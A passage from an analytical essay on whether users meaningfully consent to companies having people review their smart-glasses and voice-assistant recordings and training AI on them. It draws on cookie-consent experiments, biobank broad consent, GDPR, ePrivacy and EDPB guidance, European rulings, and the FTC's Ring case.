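Utz and colleagues compared this with about three million decisions from Cookiebot, which supplies cookie notices to websites. Visitors accepted 98.84% of the time when the boxes were ticked in advance and 5.59% of the time when they were not. If visitors to websites with and without pre-ticked boxes were otherwise alike, these rates imply that only about six in every hundred people who accepted the ticked boxes would have ticked them themselves.

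The other 94 may not have objected to cookies. Many probably didn't care and just wanted to read the page. A box that starts empty wrongly records their indifference as refusal, and one that starts ticked wrongly records it as consent. But indifference isn't permission, and a company that wants permission learns more from users who tick a box than from users who leave one ticked.

Defaults can also record refusals that nobody chose. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) examined the signals that websites use to opt out of AI training, which by law are supposed to express the rightholder's decision. On lists of Czech and Slovak websites, about three quarters of the opt-outs came from a default set by one dominant platform. An AI company could fairly argue that those signals do not show what the website owners wanted, but by the same reasoning, a default setting does not show that its own customers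 consented if they never opened the settings menu.

Design affects active choices too. Utz and colleagues tested a cookie notice whose only button was "Accept". When the button was highlighted in colour, 50.8% of phone users pressed it, compared with 39.2% when it was a plain text link. The median visitor took four or five seconds to answer a simple notice. A prominent "Continue" button on the setup screen for a new pair of glasses might well have a similar effect, because the buyer wants to get past the screen.

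Bundling seems to raise acceptance. More website visitors agreed to cookies when they could only accept or decline all of them than when they could choose by category or by company. Some of the difference may come from the effort of ticking boxes. Even so, if a company offers one switch for storage, review and training, part of its acceptance rate may come from the lack of finer choices.

#### Wording

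Wording had much less effect than the default. In an experiment with 32,225 visitors, Utz and colleagues compared "uses cookies" with "collects your data" and found only a small difference in what people did. A link to the privacy policy made no significant difference. This is evidence against the idea that a company can fix a vague consent screen by linking to a longer document.

A more recent experiment suggests that replacing "improve" with "train AI" might not change many minds either. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 300 American ChatGPT users to rate how appropriate it was for someone to share their conversations in each of 30 short scenarios. The recipient, the purpose, the type of conversation and several other details varied at random.

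Changing the purpose from improving users' experience with AI to training future AI models changed the rating by 0.38 points on a 100-point scale, too little to distinguish from chance. Not telling people that their data had been collected lowered the rating by 4.15 points compared with asking for consent in advance. The baseline scenario included advance consent, anonymised conversations and the removal of personal details, but its estimated rating was still only 41, below the midpoint.

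People in this study cared somewhat about whether anyone asked them, but apparently not about which of these two purposes the company gave. The scenarios did not compare a human reader with software, so they can't show whether mentioning reviewers would matter, though Malkin and colleagues' results suggest that it would. If a consent screen has room for only one more fact, "people may look at this" is probably more useful than a technical account of training.

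### Refusing and taking it back

The penalty for refusing is too high if the user loses something they need that the company could easily have provided anyway. Users may also expect a penalty that doesn't exist. In a voluntary survey that accompanied the cookie experiments, 28 of 94 respondents wrongly thought that declining would keep them out of the website. Their mistake is understandable, because other websites do shut people out. The respondents were a tiny, self-selected share of visitors.

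AI companies have given users similar reasons for suspicion. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) collects social media complaints, including one from a user who understood that getting an email feature meant letting the provider train language models on all their emails. Another user found that their privacy settings changed back after every major update. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025), which also draws on online discussions, found people who reported bugs after opting out and felt that these pushed them to share their data. Such posts show why a user might leave data sharing on even if they could turn it off for free, but they don't show how common the problems are, and the bugs may have had other causes.

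For *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (2018), Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub asked 17 smart speaker users in the summer of 2017 to keep a diary for a week, then interviewed them at home. They also interviewed 17 people who had considered buying a speaker and decided against it. The users had few privacy worries, but some of their reasons were poor, such as believing that they weren't interesting enough for anyone to bother with or that no company could feasibly store so much audio. They largely trusted the manufacturers, mainly because they had to in order to use the speaker. The study was small, recruited from around one American university, and is nearly a decade old. Still, the users' trust looks more like a result of owning the speaker than a reason for agreeing to anything.

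The option to withdraw consent is even weaker in practice. In Malkin and colleagues' survey, 56.0% of owners did not know there was a page where they could review their recordings. Among those who did, almost half didn't know they could delete anything there. Only 8% of participants had ever deleted a recording, yet after listening to five of their own, 44.8% wanted to delete at least one. Many owners hadn't known what was on the companies' servers, so leaving recordings there didn't mean they were content with all of them.

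Even a user who opts out promptly can't undo past review or training. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024), which concerns messaging services, recommends that companies state this limit clearly when they offer an opt-out from training. That is a good reason to get the first answer right, because the user can't fully reverse a hasty opt-in.

### Medical research databases

A company could point out that medicine accepts consent to uses nobody has thought of yet. UK Biobank, a health research database, recruited about half a million people aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010. They gave blood and other samples, answered questions and allowed access to their health records. They agreed to health-related research in general, which ethicists call broad consent, because nobody could list the studies scientists would want to do fifteen years later.

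If half a million UK Biobank participants can validly agree to unspecified medical research, it seems strange to say that a wearer can't agree to unspecified product development. Asking the participants about every study would exhaust them and probably leave researchers with a smaller, less representative group. Manson and O'Neill's point about specificity also applies, since hundreds of detailed requests would not obviously respect participants more than one general request.

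But Biobank participants knew the central fact, that researchers would study them, and volunteered for that reason, whereas people buy glasses for their own use. The participants' consent also comes with limits that other people enforce. A research ethics committee has to approve the database, and UK Biobank checks that each project applying for access is health-related and in the public interest. Researchers receive data without names and sign an agreement about what they may do with it. Participants can ask UK Biobank to stop contacting them, collecting further information about them, or using their data in future research.

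Some bioethicists describe broad consent as agreement to a system of governance rather than to particular studies. The participant can't foresee the research but knows that someone other than the researcher must approve it. A device company normally decides for itself whether to use last year's pictures for a new product. It may have a conscientious privacy team, and regulators may intervene later, but the customer has no independent committee to rely on beforehand.

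Committee oversight like a biobank's would be far too heavy for requests to play the next song. It also can't make participants willing, since a committee may approve research that some of them dislike. The comparison still suggests a rough rule that the less people can know about future uses when they agree, the more outside control those uses need. Companies that ask users to "help improve" a product seek consent about as broad as a biobank's, usually without the controls that make that breadth acceptable.

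### One switch and three recordings

Suppose a woman buys glasses with an AI assistant. During setup she sees a switch, off by default, labelled "Help improve our glasses". The company states underneath that it will use her recordings to improve the product. She turns the switch on, knowing that the assistant works just as well with it off. She can later turn it off and delete stored recordings. These terms are better than those many real customers get.

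Over the following year, a contractor transcribes her command "set a timer for nine minutes", in which the software had mistaken "nine" for "five". The glasses wrongly detect their wake word while she is getting dressed and take a picture of her bedroom, and an annotator labels the picture. Finally, the company uses a picture she took of her street to train the object detector in its new home security camera.

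| Condition | Timer command transcribed | Bedroom picture labelled | Street picture trains a camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knew what was proposed | Partly; nobody mentioned people | No | No; the switch mentioned only glasses |
| She agreed to that act | Arguably | No | No |
| She could refuse | Yes | Only by refusing everything | Only by refusing everything |
| She could withdraw | Until the contractor listened | In theory, if she found the picture | Only for later training |

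The timer command comes closest to valid consent. She chose to speak to the assistant, the contractor corrected the sort of mistake she would expect "improve" to cover, and the recording revealed almost nothing about her. But the company did not disclose under the switch that a person would listen. If it had, her consent would be hard to fault. The omission makes her consent defective, though this matters little for this recording. It might have mattered a good deal if she had been dictating a message to her doctor.

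The user's opt-in was not meaningful consent for the bedroom picture, because she did not decide to take it and didn't know it existed. People can consent to risks, as a patient who agrees to an operation accepts the chance of an infection, but only if someone has told them about those risks. The company would have had to tell her that the glasses sometimes take pictures by mistake and that people may see them, ideally with some idea of how often.

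Even then, the reply explains only how the company got the picture. Nobody had to label it. The annotator, or software that checked for false activations, could have rejected it because it showed an unmade bed and a half-dressed woman. The company instead used a picture it had taken by mistake, whereas a surgeon who causes an infection tries to cure it.

The street picture is less intrusive, but its use matches the opt-in least. The owner of the glasses may not mind at all, and perhaps no person looked at the picture during training. But she agreed to improve her glasses, and the company used the picture to build a security camera. In the 2019 survey, owners accepted improvements to the assistant for 74.0% of recordings and new functions from the same company for 66.1%, while they rejected functions from other companies for 49.7%. Acceptance fell as the use moved further from the device they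 had bought. A security camera she may never own seems further from her glasses than a new function on them, but closer than another company's product.

A user could give more meaningful consent if she were asked at several points instead of once. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes a framework for extended reality devices that spreads consent over setup, prompts in context, continuing controls and later review. If a device accidentally photographed her bedroom, a prompt that evening saying "we took this picture by mistake, may we keep it?" would let her decide about that specific picture. She would almost certainly say no, which may be one reason a company would rather rely on a single opt-in setting.

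### Whether the conditions ask too much

An obvious objection is that if consent requires knowledge, specificity, and the freedom to refuse and withdraw, then most everyday agreements are void. People accept mortgages, gym memberships and anaesthetics without understanding them, and hardly anyone reads terms of service. It therefore seems unfair to hold smart glasses to a standard that a car rental would fail.

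In a passage quoted in Testing Treatments' *Rethinking informed consent*, Manson and O'Neill hoped that "the juggernaut of informed consent requirements" in medicine would be "reformed and reduced". On privacy, Solove rejects the American habit of treating silence as agreement, but he thinks the European demand for express consent fails too. He argues that people receive requests from thousands of organisations, and that even experts can't fully understand what algorithms will do with personal data.

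The reply is right that consent doesn't require complete understanding. A wearer doesn't need to know what a gradient is, and if the company asked about every use of every recording, wearers would soon tap through the questions as wearily as they do cookie notices. The reply is also right that imperfect consent can still count, since the woman with the timer did give the company some permission.

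The argument that everyday consent works without long explanations is much less persuasive when applied to human review. Everyday consent works that way because both sides already share most of the relevant expectations. A barber doesn't need to tell customers that he will touch their heads. But we ordinarily expect a business to mention anything that would surprise a customer and that the customer might well refuse. A hotel that let trainee decorators look through guests' rooms while the guests were asleep could not defend itself by saying that nobody reads hotel terms. Adding a sentence about human review to a setup screen, and perhaps a separate switch, is a modest demand.

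The reply is stronger for AI training, where the relevant facts are harder to state briefly and the effects on any one person are usually smaller. A company could reasonably get a fairly general agreement to training if it said which products the training was for and allowed human review of the recordings only when the user had also agreed to that.

Solove proposes that the law stop treating consent as all or nothing. He argues that most privacy consent is fictitious, and that the law should admit this rather than keep trying to make it real. He calls such agreement "murky consent". In the article's abstract, he writes that it should authorise only "a very restricted and weak license to use data", with firm limits on what organisations may do. Under such a licence, tapping "help improve" might allow a contractor to correct a nine-minute timer, but it would not allow anyone to label the bedroom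 picture, even if the switch was large and the user had read the line beneath it.

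## What European and British law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law, and Britain kept a close copy of it after leaving the Union. It covers any recording that someone could use to identify a person, even if it has no name attached. Most duties fall on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to use the data. A controller needs one of six legal grounds for each use. Consent is the best known, but a company whose consent screen fails the legal test may be able to rely on another ground.

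### One switch and the legal test of consent

The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of what a person wants, given through a statement or a clear action. The person must be able to withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it, and the company must be able to prove that they consented. These requirements are similar to the ethical test, but a regulator can fine a company that doesn't meet them.

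If a setting is already on when the wearer gets the glasses, leaving it on is not consent under the GDPR. Silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes don't count, and the EU's Court of Justice applied that rule in 2019 to Planet49, a company that ran online prize draws with a pre-ticked box for cookies. Meta has had a single switch covering storage, human review and AI training for assistant captures since September 2026, and it appears to be on by default. Before then, wearers had no switch for these captures. Meta told the BBC in April 2026 that it gets "clear user consent" for human review, which is hard to reconcile with these settings, at least in the GDPR's sense of consent. Meta may be relying on a different legal ground in Europe, in which case the switch is a way to object rather than to consent.

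The law also expects separate consent for separate purposes, and it presumes that consent isn't free if people can't choose between uses individually where that would be appropriate. A company could argue that storage, review and training all serve the single purpose of improving the assistant. This argument is fair for storage and training, since a company can hardly train on pictures it hasn't kept. It is weaker for human review, because training can happen without it and many people mind it more. The GDPR doesn't mention human review, so how far a company has to separate it from other uses is a matter of interpretation.

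Consent is informed only if the wearer knows at least who the controller is and what the purposes of the processing are. The request for consent must also be distinct from other matters and use plain language. A label about storing "visual data" is not enough on its own, but a company can add the missing facts on the same screen. A clause about "manual (human)" review in the terms is a poor substitute for stating those facts on the consent screen.

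Whether consent is freely given depends largely on what a person loses by refusing. In September 2025 Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), welcomed Meta's decision to ask Facebook and Instagram users for consent to targeted adverts, and said that targeting people under the standard terms was "not in line with UK law" (ICO, 2025). Advertising has its own rules, including an absolute right to object to direct marketing, so the ICO's position doesn't automatically extend to AI training. But it shows that the regulator won't treat accepting the terms as permission for everything in them. Meta's new switch would better meet the requirement that consent be freely given, because a wearer who turns it off loses only some visual reminders.

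When someone withdraws consent, the company must stop using the recordings it still has, and normally must erase them if it has no other legal ground for keeping them. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier review or training illegal. Meta's switch affects only later pictures. If consent were Meta's legal ground, it would have to stop using the older ones too.

### Consent to take data from a device

Europe has a second consent rule, which most people know from cookie notices. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires the user's consent before anyone stores information on the user's device or reads information already there. The rule protects the device, so it applies even to data that identifies nobody. A company doesn't need consent for storage or access that is strictly necessary to provide a service the user explicitly requested.

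That exception covers uploading a photograph of a supermarket shelf to find out which jars contain nuts, but not uploading it to train a model. In its 2021 guidelines on voice assistants, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) likewise wrote that a company needs consent to access data on the device for any purpose other than carrying out the user's request.

The directive regulates access to the device and says little about later use of the data. This gives some support to a company that argues it reads the device only once, when it uploads the picture to answer the question, and that later uses of the copy on its server don't involve reading the device. But if that argument were accepted, a company could avoid the rule for almost any use of the data by naming one use that was necessary at the moment of upload.

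False activations are a problem for companies under this rule. When the glasses mistake a remark for a command, nobody has explicitly requested a service, so the exception seems not to cover even the upload. A company that wanted to keep such recordings would have had to ask the device's user in advance, though Article 5(3) does not require it to ask the user's guests.

Britain has the same basic rule in its own regulations, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added exceptions. One lets online services improve themselves by collecting statistics about how people use them, provided users get clear information and an easy way to object. A company could rely on this exception to count failed commands, but would struggle to use it to justify having a contractor watch a video from someone's bedroom.

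### Grounds other than consent

A company may use personal data if this is necessary for a contract with the person concerned. This ground suits answering the wearer's question. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court of Justice held that the use must be objectively indispensable to what the customer has bought or signed up for. Training AI on the wearer's pictures is not indispensable to answering questions about them, since Google promises to answer without training. This ground also can't cover the other customer in the supermarket, who has no contract with Meta.

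That leaves legitimate interests, which is the most flexible ground and the one AI companies most need. The EDPB (2024) dealt with it in Opinion 28/2024, after the Irish data protection authority asked how companies could justify using it to develop and deploy AI models. The answer disappointed anyone hoping for a ban. Meta, Google and OpenAI can in principle rely on this ground, as heise online's *AI and the GDPR* reported at the time, but each has to pass a test with three steps:

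1. The company has a legitimate interest, which must be lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative.
2. The use is necessary, so that no less intrusive method would serve the interest reasonably well.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data don't outweigh the company's interest.

The first step is easy for makers of assistants. The Board lists a conversational agent that helps users as an example of a suitable interest, according to SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models*, a summary by a British society for technology lawyers. Commercial motives don't disqualify an interest.

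Necessity is harder to show. Companies could use paid volunteers, synthetic scenes or recordings from people who opted in, though each has drawbacks. In a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors, the Court of Justice pointed out that the association could have told the members beforehand and asked for their consent. A company with an app on the wearer's phone can ask too, and that would seem to count as a less intrusive method. The company's best answer would be that too few people would agree, or that those who did would not have the range of accents it needs.

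The balance depends heavily on what people reasonably expect. In the 2023 Meta case, the Court accepted that product improvement could be a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could outweigh users' rights, given the scale of Meta's data collection and that users could not reasonably expect it. The IoT M2M Council, a trade body for connected devices, complains in *EU EDPB tightens IoT data collection clause* that the Board gives "exceptionally weak weight" to commercial innovation or product optimisation on its own. The council has an interest in making the rules sound severe. Still, more than half of the British chatbot users surveyed in 2024 didn't know that a company could use their data to improve a model, so a company can't easily claim that people expect this use.

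A company can improve its legal position with safeguards. The safeguards in the Board's opinion include filters on a model's output and techniques for suppressing personal data after training, according to IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*. The Board also wants developers to avoid sensitive or intrusive sources and to exclude material that could harm vulnerable people. This advice was about collecting data from websites, but a camera on someone's face at home is more intrusive than most websites.

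The three steps do not treat human review and training alike. A company has a strong case for letting an engineer open one recording to find out why a customer's glasses keep misfiring. It has a much weaker case for regularly sending contractors difficult recordings, many of them probably accidental, because people recorded by accident least expect anyone else to see or hear them.

#### Models that have already learned

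The Irish authority also asked when a trained model counts as anonymous, which matters because the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data. According to IAPP's *EDPB opinion sheds light on lawful AI training, DPA discretion*, the Board answered that it should be very unlikely that anyone could identify people whose data went into the model, or extract such data by querying it. Regulators have to check this model by model. A small object detector could well pass, but anonymity is harder to show for a model that generates realistic images or speech.

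According to *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment*, regulators can fine a company that trained a model illegally and order it to delete the training data or even the model. But illegal training doesn't automatically make later use of the model illegal. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* explains that the GDPR no longer applies to the model's further use if the company made the personal data anonymous before deployment and regulators have examined that claim. The model may therefore stay on the market even if a wearer proves that the company misused their picture to train it.

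### The Cologne ruling on Meta's training

In the best-known European court decision on legitimate interests and AI training, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused on 23 May 2025 to issue an urgent order blocking Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia had requested the order, and Meta was due to start the training four days after the ruling.

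The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and found that no less intrusive method would have worked as well. In weighing that interest against users' interests, they gave weight to the posts already being public. Meta had also announced its plans, removed direct identifiers such as email addresses, and given users time to object or make their posts private.

Meta could cite the ruling for its glasses, but few of those facts apply to them. The pictures that the glasses take to answer questions are unpublished, and search engines can't find them. For nearly two years, wearers could object only by giving up the feature. The other people in the pictures usually got no announcement, and many have no Meta account through which to object. The court also examined the case only briefly, in urgent proceedings, and its decision doesn't bind other courts.

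One part of the ruling would help a maker of smart glasses a good deal. The court held that when public posts contain sensitive details about people other than the poster, the GDPR's ban on using those details would apply to those people only once they asked Meta to remove them. Someone named in a public post has a chance of finding it, but a patient recorded by a passerby's glasses in a hospital corridor has almost no chance of finding the recording, so a rule that depends on a request would give that patient little real protection.

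### Recordings from a bedroom or a clinic

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of data revealing a person's health, sex life, sexual orientation, religion, ethnic origin and a few other matters, unless a listed exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and data that the person has manifestly made public, but not legitimate interests. A company that has passed the three-step test for training in general therefore can't rely on legitimate interests to train on a video of two people having sex.

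A recording of an empty bedroom reveals little about anyone's sex life, but many recordings fall between that and clearly sensitive data. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that the strict rules applied to publishing the name of someone's spouse, because the name could indirectly reveal their sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a recording of a recognisable woman in a fertility clinic's waiting room is probably health data. In the 2023 Meta case the Court added that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban, whatever the company was looking for.

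In 2019 the EDPB advised that video of a person in a wheelchair counts as health data only if someone uses it to work out facts about the person's health. A company that only wants to teach a model to recognise chairs could argue that it draws no such conclusions. This argument is stronger for training than for human review, because a contractor who watches someone receive an injection learns about their health even if the task was to label furniture.

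The Board does not seem inclined to relax the rule. According to a news item republished by Europrivacy, draft guidelines that were open for comment until 30 October 2026 contain no general exemption from Article 9, and regulators would have to decide case by case whether the Court's reasoning applies.

Explicit consent also has to come from the person recorded. A wearer can give it for a picture of their own body, but not for their partner or the doctor's next patient. For most recordings of sex or medical treatment, the practical way to comply is to discard them before any reviewer sees them. This requires software that recognises such scenes, and a company whose assistant already recognises many other things will have trouble arguing that it can't build it.

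### Reuse for another purpose

Purpose limitation means that a company must collect data for specified purposes and may not reuse it for an incompatible one. To judge compatibility, the company considers how closely the purposes are linked, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the reuse could affect people, and any safeguards. If it relied on consent to collect the data, it normally has to ask for consent again before using the data for a new purpose.

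Most of those factors would weigh against a company that took a picture to answer a question about a plant and later wants to train a security camera on it. Using the picture to correct the plant recogniser is easier to defend. Companies can avoid the compatibility question by listing improvement as a purpose from the start, but that purpose has to be specific. The EDPB's predecessor warned in 2013 that "improving users' experience" is usually too vague without more detail. Meta used similar wording in 2026, when it told the BBC that contractors review what people share with its assistant "to improve people's experience with the glasses", as Vallance reports.

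### Contractors, recipients and transfers to Kenya

When Meta sends pictures to an outsourcing company for labelling, the GDPR normally treats the contractor as a processor, which may act only on the documented instructions of the controller, Meta. The contract must bind staff to confidentiality and require adequate security, and the contractor may not bring in a subcontractor without authorisation. When the work ends, the contractor must delete or return the data. It must also allow Meta to carry out audits. Sama told the BBC that its policies were "rigorously audited" but did not say by whom.

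A controller remains responsible for personal data when it hires a contractor to process it. It may only use contractors that offer sufficient guarantees of compliance, and regulators can fine it for what a contractor does on its behalf. Meta's explanation for ending the Sama contract could therefore also count against the company. If Sama failed to meet Meta's standards on privacy, a regulator could ask why Meta was sending it European customers' recordings.

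People have a right to know where their data goes, but a privacy notice may list only "categories of recipients", even one as vague as "third party vendors and service providers". The Court of Justice ruled in January 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that when someone formally requests their data, the company must name the actual recipients unless it can't identify them or the request is plainly excessive. A European wearer could therefore have found out about Sama by making such a request. The right covers the names of companies that received the data, but not normally those of individual employees who looked at it.

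The notice must also disclose transfers outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Poland's data protection authority, UODO, warns wearers in a leaflet that data from smart glasses may end up in countries without adequate protection. The European Commission can declare that a country's law protects data adequately, and companies may then send data there without further formalities. The Commission had made no such declaration for Kenya when the Swedish newspapers published their investigation in February 2026, though Kenya had opened talks with it.

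Without an adequacy decision, a company usually relies on standard contractual clauses. These are terms drafted by the Commission in which the foreign recipient promises European levels of protection. Since a 2020 ruling by the Court of Justice, the company must also check whether the other country's law, especially on government access, would stop the recipient from keeping those promises. Britain has its own contract and a similar assessment. These requirements apply even if the pictures stay on a server in Ireland, because the EDPB treats viewing by a contractor abroad as a transfer.

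European law permits a worker in Nairobi to label a picture from Stockholm if the right paperwork is in place. That paperwork protects the wearer against a careless contractor or an intrusive government, but it does not affect whether Meta had a legal ground for showing the picture to anyone.

### The Board's statement on smart glasses

The EDPB addressed smart glasses specifically on 13 October 2026. Its 36-paragraph statement names no manufacturer and binds no company (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers to meet GDPR*). But national regulators sit on the Board, so the statement is a good guide to how they will interpret the law.

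The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) first addressed who is responsible. Wearers are exempt from the GDPR when they act for purely personal or household reasons, for instance when they share a photo only with a friend. They lose the exemption and become controllers if they post the photo on a public social media account or wear the glasses for work or politics. The EDPB wants regulators to read the exemption narrowly. It cites a 2014 judgment in which a Czech homeowner lost the exemption because his security camera also filmed the street. Applied strictly, that judgment would remove the exemption for much of what people do with the glasses outdoors, but the EDPB did not go that far.

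The companies behind the glasses are not exempt, even if the wearer is. The Board's main example of a company acting as controller is an AI provider that analyses a camera image that includes other people to answer the wearer's question about their surroundings. The shopper's question about the jars fits this example. The provider decides how the system works and what happens to the picture, so it has its own duties towards the other customer.

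Controllers also "should not rely on the users' actions" to meet their obligations, the Board wrote, giving transparency towards other people as an example. Meta advises wearers to show others when the recording light is on and to avoid filming in private spaces, according to Vallance. That is sensible advice, but under the Board's reading Meta keeps its duty whether or not wearers follow it. The EU's Court of Justice had already taken a similar position in December 2025, in a case about body cameras worn by ticket inspectors on Stockholm's public transport. It held that an operator collects such footage directly from the people filmed, who are therefore entitled to information at the time of recording.

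The Board was doubtful about every legal ground a company might use for bystanders. A company would find it difficult to get valid consent from people who have no relationship with it, and consent after the recording "would not be valid", according to the passages quoted in SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026). Legitimate interests remain a possible ground, but the Board thought they would be "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for AI training, or for commercial purposes beyond the service the wearer asked for. Its reason was that bystanders don't expect either use and may not know they are being recorded.

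The EDPB added in its press release that any new purpose must be compatible with the original one. The quoted passages do not specifically mention human review to improve the product, but it seems to be one of those further commercial purposes, since the wearer only asked for an answer.

The Board tied its doubts to "the current insufficient transparency", so a company would have a better case if bystanders could reliably tell when glasses were recording. The Board suggested sounds, better lights and phone alerts for this purpose. The company would still have to show that people who notice a light expect the picture to be used to train a model, and most people would probably infer only that the wearer was filming.

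### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The GDPR changes described here were not law in early December 2026. The Commission proposed them in November 2025 as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital rules, known as the digital omnibus. A separate part of the package, which amended the AI Act, took effect in July 2026.

The Commission's text would add an article confirming that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The balancing test would remain, and companies would have to minimise the data, be more open about their use of it and give people an unconditional right to object. The article would not apply where other laws require consent, which could matter a great deal for data taken from devices. The Commission also proposed a new exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that gets into training sets despite efforts to keep it out. Companies would have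 to remove any such data they found, or keep it out of the model's output if removing it took disproportionate effort.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. It kept the express recognition of legitimate interests but dropped the unconditional right to object (Soares, 2026, *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage to Train*). The Council's text refers instead to Article 21 of the GDPR, which lets people object on grounds relating to their own situation but lets the company continue processing their data if it has compelling reasons.

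Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy organisation noyb, told Soares that the Council's version would reduce people's control and let companies "continue training without obstacles". People would have to justify their objections while the company carried on. She is right that the Council's version gives people less control than the Commission's text. But it changes current law less than her criticism suggests, because Article 21 already applies to training based on legitimate interests. People would lose a stronger right that the Commission had offered them in exchange for making the legal ground more certain.

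The main argument for the changes is that they would provide that certainty. The Commission wants to reduce compliance work and the fatigue caused by too many consent requests, according to the IoT M2M Council. A company planning an expensive training run would like to know beforehand that one country's regulator won't reject a legal ground that another's accepts. But Opinion 28/2024 already allows legitimate interests in principle, so a clause that repeats this and keeps the balancing test would settle less than its supporters hope. Its most likely effect is on the balancing test, where companies could argue that lawmakers have endorsed AI training as a worthwhile aim.

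The dispute over objections matters somewhat less for bystanders, because even an unconditional right to object is no use to people who never learn they were filmed. Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, who runs the German organisation HateAid, told Soares that the first hurdle is knowing that someone has filmed you.

The European Parliament and the Council must agree on a single text before anything changes. Soares reports that five member states, including France and Germany, want a common EU approach to the glasses in the meantime. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, has said she is confident in the existing rules. A Dutch court may act first, with a ruling due by 24 December in one of several European cases about people filmed by the glasses. It is considering a request to bar Meta from training on recordings of people in the Netherlands.

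### The British regulator's questions to Meta

Within days of the Swedish investigation, Britain's regulator called the workers' claims "concerning" and told the BBC that it would write to Meta to ask how the company was meeting its obligations. The Independent's *UK data watchdog writes to Meta over concerning claims intimate footage* reported soon afterwards that the regulator had written and would consider Meta's response. The regulator said that users should be in control and that companies must be open about their use of data, including when they use it to train AI. *Meta faces UK, EU privacy scrutiny after report on AI glasses content* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2026) reported that the Irish authority had also written to Meta by 5 March 2026. The Irish letter may matter more in the long run, because Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin and the Irish authority is its lead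 supervisor for the whole EU.

The public has learned little since. On 30 March, the British regulator refused a request for its correspondence with Meta about smart glasses, according to an entry in its disclosure log, ICO's *IC-487988-F4L7* (2026). The regulator does not appear to have announced any findings or penalty by early December. A letter asking for information is not a formal investigation, so the lack of an outcome doesn't mean the regulator has cleared Meta.

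When Meta launched its Muse AI product in Britain in November, the ICO announced that Meta had agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. The ICO had told Meta before the launch that users "and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data, according to its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). The statement doesn't mention Meta's glasses, but if the ICO applied the same standard to them, Meta would have to offer some control to people who have never opened its app.

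## What United States law requires

The United States has no general privacy statute like the GDPR. A company there usually doesn't need a legal ground before it shows customers' recordings to contractors or trains AI on them. Whether it needed consent depends on narrower laws, and most cases rely on one or more of these:

- Deception: the Federal Trade Commission Act bans claims and omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices.
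- Unfairness: the same act bans practices that cause substantial injury, if consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury and the benefits don't outweigh it.
- Wiretapping: federal and state laws ban intercepting or secretly recording private communications without consent.
- Children's privacy: a federal law known as COPPA requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13, and limits how long the service may keep it.
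- State law: states have their own rules on privacy, false advertising and biometric data such as voiceprints.

About twenty states have general privacy statutes. Most let people opt out of the sale of their data, and many require opt-in consent for sensitive data such as health information. California's regulations come closest to Europe's purpose limitation, because a company needs consent for uses that consumers would not reasonably expect. But Californians can't sue over violations of that rule, because the state's privacy statute allows private suits only over certain data breaches. People who object to human review therefore tend to sue under older laws on eavesdropping and advertising.

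### The Ring case

Ring makes video doorbells and indoor cameras, and customers often use the cameras as baby monitors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Ring in May 2023, five years after Amazon bought the company. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine had access to every customer's videos until September 2017, and could download them without restriction until July 2017.

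One employee spent part of that summer watching thousands of recordings from the cameras of at least 81 women. He looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". When a colleague reported him, her supervisor at first told her it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts.

Some Ring staff watched customers' videos as part of their job, for example to label people and objects so that Ring could train its algorithms. The FTC accepted that this might be a business purpose but objected to how Ring had asked for permission. Before December 2017, Ring's terms mentioned a right to use recordings for product improvement in the middle of a long legal text, but did not tell customers that people would watch the recordings. Over the next few weeks, Ring relied on a description in its privacy policy and a box that customers ticked to accept its terms and policy. The FTC put "consent"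 in quotation marks when it described that box.

The FTC accused Ring of deceiving customers about security, but it challenged human review of recordings as an unfair practice, so it didn't need to find a broken promise about reviewers. It argued that people had watched recordings from customers' private rooms without the customers' knowledge or consent, and that customers had no way of finding out. Ring settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court tested this argument.

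#### What Ring had to pay and delete

Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million. The FTC later sent customers 117,044 refunds totalling more than $5.6 million, or about $48 each.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) also required Ring to delete, within 30 days, recordings from before March 2018 that its staff or contractors had reviewed and annotated for research and development. Ring had 90 days to delete any models or algorithms it had developed from that work. If deleting a model was technically infeasible, Ring's chief executive had to explain why in a sworn statement. Deleting a whole model avoids the difficulty of removing the influence of particular recordings from it, but the exception could apply where the old model had become part of many newer ones.

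The order also included the text of an email Ring had to send to affected customers. The email told them that too many employees and contractors had been able to see their videos, but did not mention that Ring had trained models on some of those videos.

#### Affirmative express consent

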